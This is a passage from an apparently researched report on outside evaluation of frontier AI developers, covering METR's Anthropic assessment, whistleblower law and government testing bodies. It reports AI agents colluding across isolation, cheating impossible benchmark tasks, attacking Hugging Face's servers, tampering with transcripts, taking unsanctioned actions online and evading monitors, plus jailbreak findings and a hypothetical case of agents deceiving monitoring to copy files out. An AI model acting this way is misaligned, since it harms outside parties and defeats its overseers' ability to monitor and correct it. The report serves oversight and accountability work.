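Another question is how much of the doubling must be due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's two figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. That matches treating 80% as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. METR's estimate is enough if the policy requires only that the doubling be mainly due to AI, but 1.7 falls short if AI must have produced all of it.

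Other parts of the wording favour Cotra. Anthropic meets the first condition if it expects progress at twice the old rate, and the second requires only that this progress be plausibly attributable to AI. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold comes close to expecting that it will. The threshold is also meant to give early warning, so it would be odd to require proof before treating it as crossed.

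Based on the published evidence, METR's "plausible" still seems the better-supported word for July, and Cotra's reading is reasonable for November. Readers cannot see most of the evidence that might settle the matter.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's most informative evidence so that confidential information would not help other developers move faster. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

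METR handled the redactions by including a table in the report's section on its process that lists important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. This is more useful than a general warning that something is missing because readers can see which kinds of evidence METR had to leave out, though they still can't weigh that evidence.

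The published report and the commentary on it show how unevenly the redactions fell across METR's main questions:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | The AECI estimate, including unreleased models, and its alternatives | A wide range of other evidence for acceleration, and more detailed estimates |
| How much of it is due to AI? | A guess of about 80%, the ruling-out of training compute, and some staff opinions | METR's main reasons for attributing it to AI |
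| Could it speed up further? | The conclusion that METR saw no clear bottleneck | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |

Readers can therefore check much of the answer to the first question but very little of the answers to the other two. This is unfortunate, because the answer to the second determines whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, and the answer to the third bears most directly on what happens next.

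Anthropic's reason is more convincing here than it would be for an ordinary safety test, because an analysis of what is and isn't holding back a leading AI company's research would be close to a set of instructions for its competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, made this argument on X. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

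In its October announcement, Anthropic said that it would give evaluators deep access and have them "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. Three weeks later, in November, the public got the conclusions but only a minority of the important evidence. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In its 2025 review, by contrast, METR called Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

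Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The team did not all agree even after seeing all the evidence. The full report might persuade some readers that the acceleration is larger than METR thinks, and others that it is smaller.

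### How outsiders used the findings

Forecasters changed their predictions within days. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now all expect an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group qualified its reasoning with "If they're right". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards AI progress feeding on itself, and also took the report at face value.

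Cotra tried to work out what it would take to double the growth rate of a model's capability. She treated capability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add up. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

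Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experiment compute. With compute unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settled on roughly ten times.

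Cotra's estimate is close to 12, the average figure Anthropic's staff gave in informal Slack polls about how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The match doesn't count for much, because METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own number very uncertain. With slightly different modelling assumptions, she could have got five or twenty. The redactions left outsiders using a textbook formula and an emoji poll to estimate something METR had studied from Anthropic's own data.

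All of these reactions depend on the same small team. Several forecasters shortening their timelines because of METR's estimate shows that they trust METR, but it adds no evidence that the estimate is right. If METR has misjudged AI's share of the acceleration, everyone who relied on the 80% figure has made the same mistake. Cotra had to rely on opaque judgement in November, after arguing in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on it.

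Mowshowitz was less surprised than most because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full report and whatever else the company knows.

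A subpoena would avoid much of the difficulty with publication. Anthropic says it worries that other AI developers will learn from the evidence, but a congressional committee could read it in private. The committee's staff could then judge whether the redacted material supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic needed to redact so much. Unlike METR, they would not need Anthropic's goodwill to repeat the review next year.

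However, Anthropic gave METR this material voluntarily, and a developer that saw the result end up before Congress might share less with the next evaluator or write less down. Directing the subpoena at Anthropic, as Piper proposes, would spare METR from handing over secrets it had promised to keep, but Anthropic's lawyers would still notice that an outside evaluator's report had prompted the demand.

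## Employees as sources, and the disclosures that law protects

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews with employees, who can lose their jobs for telling an outsider too much. US law protects them only if they tell certain people. OpenAI's investigation of a serious incident in the summer of 2026, and its dismissal of three safety researchers soon afterwards, drew public attention to both problems.

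### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records of the attack. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

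OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the benchmark would score them.

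The investigators planned a two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there in all. They sent OpenAI a first report with questions about how it had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back. After their second report noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a much fuller set. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought, up from about 285, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. The extra data let them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work.

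The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves.

OpenAI also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore report that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should have caught them earlier. An evaluator with that scope has few opportunities to dissent publicly, because the developer's most disputable claims are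 outside it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also edited emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they wrote that they were aware they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, as METR did after its Frontier Risk Report.

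The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and learned a little that the data could not show. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period in scope. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from one another. The investigators published both remarks but could not pursue the second because it was out of scope.

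The first remark soon looked important. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. Other researchers had found the posts. He asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had provided data for such a short period. OpenAI had reportedly known about the site for months, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

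None of this shows that OpenAI misled the investigators. It had described earlier message boards in a public presentation before the investigators published, and it gave them more data each time they found a gap. OpenAI also wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. But the investigators could only ask for records they had some reason to think existed, and talking with staff was one of the few ways to learn of them.

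### The dismissals

About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The three responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Their accounts of what happened differ:

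- Korbak had to communicate closely with the investigators to build trust. The investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies for it, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported the work.
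- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to the press about a new model architecture that might make OpenAI's systems harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no reason to leak it, because the resulting article undermined their own work.

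In separate posts, the researchers described what OpenAI had told them about why it fired them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang said she was told the reason was the executive's email.

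OpenAI denied retaliating against the three safety researchers it fired. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found clear violations. It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping the promise to embed outside evaluators.

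Constantin (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI, as part of its investigation, reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was the Redwood researcher on METR's investigation. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

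### What is established and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, or that their jobs involved contact with outside safety organisations. Wang herself says she opened an email she should not have seen.

OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, what they shared, or any evidence that it was confidential. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect, but nobody has shown publicly that it reached an outsider.

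It is also unclear whether Korbak's contact with METR contributed to his dismissal. He says OpenAI gave that contact as the only reason. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside group, which seems to imply that some of it involved such work.

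Both accounts could be partly true. If OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation, an employee could have followed the team's customs and still broken a written policy. The dismissals would then be harsh but not retaliatory. Wang's case had nothing to do with evaluators, according to her own account of what OpenAI told her.

METR presumably knows how Korbak communicated with it, so it might be able to settle part of the dispute. It declined to comment to NPR, but its confidentiality rules would probably have required that whether or not Korbak did anything wrong. An employee who gets into trouble for talking to an evaluator therefore can't expect the evaluator to speak up for them.

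### How fear of dismissal narrows what evaluators learn

The researchers wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they were allowed to do. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, because employees who don't know exactly what their dismissed colleagues did wrong can't be confident of avoiding it.

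Suppose, for illustration, that ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 40%. If only two people know, it falls from 36% to about 10%. Fear therefore reduces the evaluator's chance by a larger proportion when fewer people know, which is often the case with the most sensitive problems.

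Employees may know about such problems well before an evaluator arrives. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. An evaluator who heard this from the employees would know to ask for the monitoring records, which they might not think to do if they heard only the official account.

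Frightened employees can agree to an interview but answer only the exact question asked, leave out the context, and refer everything else to the legal department. An evaluator will usually find it hard to tell their answers from those of employees at a company where nothing is wrong. The evaluator can publish the number of interviews it held, but readers can't judge from that number how candid the employees were.

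OpenAI has a reasonable case for enforcing its rules. Safety researchers see material that rivals and foreign governments would like to have, and disappearing messages prevent a company from checking afterwards what they shared. A developer that could not discipline employees for mishandling secrets would probably let fewer employees work with evaluators. The embedded evaluations that OpenAI announced in November, with pre-approved contacts and formal confirmation of staff remarks, at least make it clearer who may talk, which could reassure the approved employees. But Korbak was also an approved contact, and he says OpenAI dismissed him for how he did the job.

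The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the evaluators in the November pilot. The researchers had feared narrower access too, and the critics quoted earlier thought the pilot fell short of what Altman had promised.

### Telling an authority and telling the public

Casar called the dismissals an apparent case of firing whistleblowers, but the legal position is less favourable to the researchers. In a post that Nolan reproduces, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law and policy organisation, wrote that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI had acted rightly, because he didn't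 know what the researchers had shared.

A developer may invite evaluators in to find problems, but one of its employees who tells them about a problem has no statutory protection for doing so. The employee depends on the developer to permit the disclosure and to agree later about what it permitted.

Evaluators have their own confidentiality agreements. The law can protect them by stopping a developer from enforcing the agreement, giving them immunity under trade-secret law, or forbidding retaliation. Few laws do all three, and nearly all laws of this kind protect reports to an authority but not to the public.

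Since 2016, a US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given individuals immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. Because the statute refers to any "individual", it covers an evaluator's staff as well as a developer's employees.

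The immunity has two gaps. It requires a suspected violation of law, but much of what worries evaluators is legal. For example, a developer may release a model based on a poor safety case without breaking any rule. The statute also mentions trade-secret law but not breach of contract, so a developer might still sue over the confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that would suppress reports of illegal conduct, but an evaluator can't rely on that without legal advice.

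Since 2011, Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has barred anyone from impeding an individual's communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged its retail clients from approaching the SEC, and an outside evaluator is in much the same position as those clients.

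The rule helps only if the problem might involve securities law. A safety problem plausibly could, because developers make claims about safety to investors. If an evaluator has seen evidence that a company told investors something materially false about a model's risks, it can take that evidence to the SEC. It can't use the rule to report a dangerous model if the company described the risks accurately.

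California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Employees can report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

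SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. All three of the dismissed researchers might have qualified, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. It also does not cover outside evaluators, even those who do the same work as protected employees. Anthropic's October terms gave METR's team employee-like access, but an agreement cannot give the team an employee's statutory protection.

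The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The last category matters most here because it would cover dangers even when no one has broken the law. Protected reports would include those made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company.

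The bill covers independent contractors as well as employees, but it is less clear whether it covers evaluators. An individual consultant hired by a developer probably qualifies. METR's staff may not, because they work for METR, which takes no payment from the developer. The bill is still a proposal, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who learn of a violation through their work, including self-employed people and those working for contractors and suppliers, so an outside evaluator would have a good argument for being covered. Reports can go to the company, a national authority, or EU bodies such as the AI Office, which opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025.

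The directive is also the only one of these laws that addresses evaluators' usual fear of losing access. Its examples of retaliation include blacklisting and the early termination of a contract, and its protection extends to the organisation the person works for. A developer that declined to renew an agreement would be harder to challenge, since it could give many other reasons for doing so. Evaluators based in the US might also struggle to use European protection against a US developer.

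The directive sometimes protects disclosure to the public. In general, the person must first report to an authority and receive no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem properly. This is the closest thing to legal protection for public dissent, but it applies only when the dissent reveals a violation of the law.

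| Law | Status | Does it cover an outside evaluator? | Whom may they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | In force since 2016 | Yes, as an individual, but it does not mention contract claims | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force since 2011 | Yes, as an individual | SEC staff |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only certain employees of the developer | California's attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company |
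| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Possibly, as an independent contractor | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Probably, if they learned of the violation through work | The company, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in limited cases |

### An evaluator who learns of an unreported incident

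Suppose an evaluator works for a nonprofit in San Francisco and has signed a confidentiality agreement with a large Californian developer. She reads a log showing that, five weeks ago, a group of AI agents deceived the developer's monitoring system and copied files to an outside server. An engineer tells her that managers found out the day after it happened and that nobody has reported it. She thinks someone outside the company should know.

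She can start with her own organisation, if the agreement lets her share information with colleagues on the project. She can also talk to a lawyer, since the federal immunity expressly covers confidential disclosures to an attorney made to report a suspected violation. She can raise the incident with the developer, which already has the information. The managers may say they did report it, or that the engineer misunderstood the log. If she has a right of appeal to a board committee, she can use that too.

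Suppose the developer confirms that it made no report. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If this counts as a critical safety incident, five weeks is past either deadline.

That is open to argument. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard this could be to apply. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tampering with their transcripts were always, as far as their reasoning revealed, trying to fool the automated scorer and not people. A developer could say the same of the agents in her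 log. But the federal immunity requires only a suspected violation, so she does not have to settle this question before she reports.

She can then go to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to accept incident reports from members of the public as well as developers. If she does so in confidence, and solely to report the suspected violation, the developer shouldn't be able to use trade-secret law against her. It might still claim that she broke the agreement, and it can decline to invite her back, and SB 53 doesn't protect her from either.

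The engineer, by contrast, can tell the attorney general if his job includes managing such risks and he reasonably believes the developer has violated SB 53, and the developer may not lawfully punish him for it. Telling the evaluator gave him no such protection, so he took a greater legal risk by talking to the person the company had brought in to look for problems than he would have by talking to the state.

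Whether she can go to other authorities depends on facts she may not know. If the developer recently assured investors that it had suffered no such incident, she can go to the SEC, and the developer may not use the confidentiality agreement to stop her. If the model is on the European market, its developer may have had to report a serious incident to the AI Office. The AI Act mainly defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as death or disruption to critical infrastructure, so copying some files might not qualify. It is less clear that the act applies if the agents were running on a model that the developer only uses internally.

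No law requires her to tell any of them. Financial auditors must in some circumstances report a client's illegal acts, and the directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories must report on the condition of the weapons, duties that later sections describe. Without such a duty, the evaluator can't tell an angry client that she had no choice, and has to explain why she chose to report.

She has much less freedom to tell a journalist, another evaluator or the readers of her report. None of the US laws described here protects those disclosures. In Europe, she might be able to go public if the AI Office did nothing for three months, or sooner if the danger was imminent. The public may not hear from the authorities either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about the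 reports, starting in 2027.

She still has to submit her own report, and the developer can use a redaction right to remove the incident as confidential. A right to describe limits would let her say only that something important is missing.

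## Government evaluators and selective publication

Some external evaluators are part of a government, so the authorities get their findings without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test leading models, often before release. Developers can't cut these evaluators' funding but can refuse them access, and the evaluators' own governments can stop them from publishing.

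### Access by agreement

CAISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement didn't mention publishing results. Memoranda like these usually record each side's intentions without creating legally enforceable duties.

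The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated the agreements. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other parts of government could take part. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not immediately explain why.

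A June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most cyber-capable models before wider release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the scheme is voluntary and that the government cannot use it to approve or block a launch.

Developers may feel less free to refuse than this suggests, because the government, unlike METR, could act against them in other ways. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" that same month on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model.

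The UK arrangements are also voluntary. The UK government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with UK AISI. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications.

### Who decides what they publish

In the US, the White House has shown that it can decide whether government evaluators publish their findings. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

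The order also set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The White House finalised the testing framework for the voluntary scheme in August but had not yet released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

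The pause works much like a developer's right to approve an evaluator's text, except that the evaluator's own employer has the power. METR could tell its readers that OpenAI had to approve its text, whereas the public learned of CAISI's instructions from a newspaper that cited unnamed sources.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers ultimately answer for what it publishes. Google DeepMind would presumably have to agree to a joint publication with the institute, but it is unclear whether a developer can block a report that the institute writes alone.

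### Reports on American and Chinese models

In late 2024 the two governments published joint reports on models from both of the original US partners. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been public for four weeks. The US testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) worked against it in most cases. The second report covered OpenAI's o1. UK AISI dates it to 18 December, the same month Apollo Research published its findings about o1 scheming. Neither report contradicted the developer's conclusion that its model was fit to release. But the Claude report contained an unflattering result about a named partner, so the 2024 agreements evidently didn't rule out publishing such results.

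These are the only full assessments of American developers' models in NIST's list of CAISI publications. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, so at most one in twenty appears there as a full assessment of an American model, though CAISI may count several evaluations for a single model. The list also has at least five assessments of Chinese models. Three of those cover models released after the June pause, so the pause either ended quickly or never applied to Chinese models.

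CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much the center can publish when it chooses to. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

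The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He was using the evaluation to promote American products, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads its email would still want to know the hijacking result.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint UK and US assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, treats Chinese and American models differently. The evaluators had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the assessment doesn't name, averaged 28.5. The assessment also reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The evaluators had switched off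 the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. That is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but it doesn't show how well the American safeguards would have worked.

### Constraint, politics or purpose

The two kinds of evaluation have different purposes. CAISI can tell an American partner about a weakness privately and wait for a fix. CyberScoop reports that an OpenAI blog post about the company's work with the two institutes credited NIST's testers with insights into two novel vulnerabilities. In that case the useful result was a safer product, and the public heard about it from the developer. The DeepSeek report was meant for people deciding whether to use a foreign model, so it makes sense that it covered cost, popularity and political bias as well as security.

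But OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't fit this explanation, because OpenAI can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. American companies that build on gpt-oss need the same information as those that build on DeepSeek. CAISI tested gpt-oss as one of its four American comparison models, but CAISI's list contains no separate assessment of it.

The same example counts against a contractual explanation, because CAISI doesn't need OpenAI's permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI might still withhold findings to protect its access to OpenAI's unreleased models, as private evaluators sometimes do. Contracts could also explain the silence about those unreleased models. The renegotiated agreements may restrict publication more than the 2024 ones did, but the announcement doesn't include their publication terms.

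CAISI may also withhold results to keep dangerous abilities secret, but it hasn't done so consistently. Its Kimi K3 assessment, published four days before Moonshot was due to make the model downloadable, showed that the model was better at attacks than the strongest open model of June. An attacker looking for a free tool could have used that information.

Political priorities are the explanation that best fits the record. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models but told it only to assess American ones, so the preference is open policy. It also predates the June pause, since CAISI's last full report on an American model came out in December 2024, a month before the change of administration. Even Senator Ted Budd, who asked the White House in June 2026 to let CAISI publish, cited only its DeepSeek evaluations as examples of its published work.

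Priorities and purposes are hard to separate completely, because the administration sets CAISI's purposes. It is clearer that voluntary access doesn't by itself prevent a government from publishing named results, since UK AISI depends on the same American companies and regularly publishes such results. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah relates in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The model was also the first to complete a second, harder exercise.

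A result like that is unlikely to annoy the developer, though. Anthropic was already restricting access to Mythos because it considered the model so powerful, and UK AISI's numbers supported that decision. Findings about weak safeguards are more awkward for companies, and the institute has sometimes pooled them. Its trends report drew on tests of more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers could bypass every system's safeguards and that protection varied across companies, but it didn't identify the weakest. METR also avoided comparing companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

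### GPT-5.5, the Mythos 5 incident and monitoring

UK AISI found in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world at individual cyber tasks. OpenAI released it to the public anyway, relying on safeguards to keep ordinary users from the dangerous abilities. In six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests showed the launch version blocking every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not verify that this version worked.

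Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word, and that a company has no obligation to listen to UK AISI. The criticism is fair. UK AISI needed more time with the final version, which only OpenAI could give it, so money or technical skill wouldn't have solved the problem. UK AISI didn't contradict OpenAI. It had broken an earlier configuration but hadn't properly tested the one OpenAI was making claims about. Apollo had faced the same problem in 2025, when it never got to test the final version of Claude Opus 4.

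On 4 August the institute reported a failure of its own. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. These totals don't show that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, because the comparison also depends on how many runs each model had.

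The report named both developers but did not contradict either. The incident was weak evidence about the product customers use, because the testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet without its cyber safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out. Still, within about a week, UK AISI published an embarrassing account of its own work and a partner's model. It may have felt it had little choice once outsiders had been targeted. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that UK AISI also changed its testing procedures and called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape".

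The institute discusses individual companies even less in its work on oversight. In May it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 interviews with experts. It later published test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

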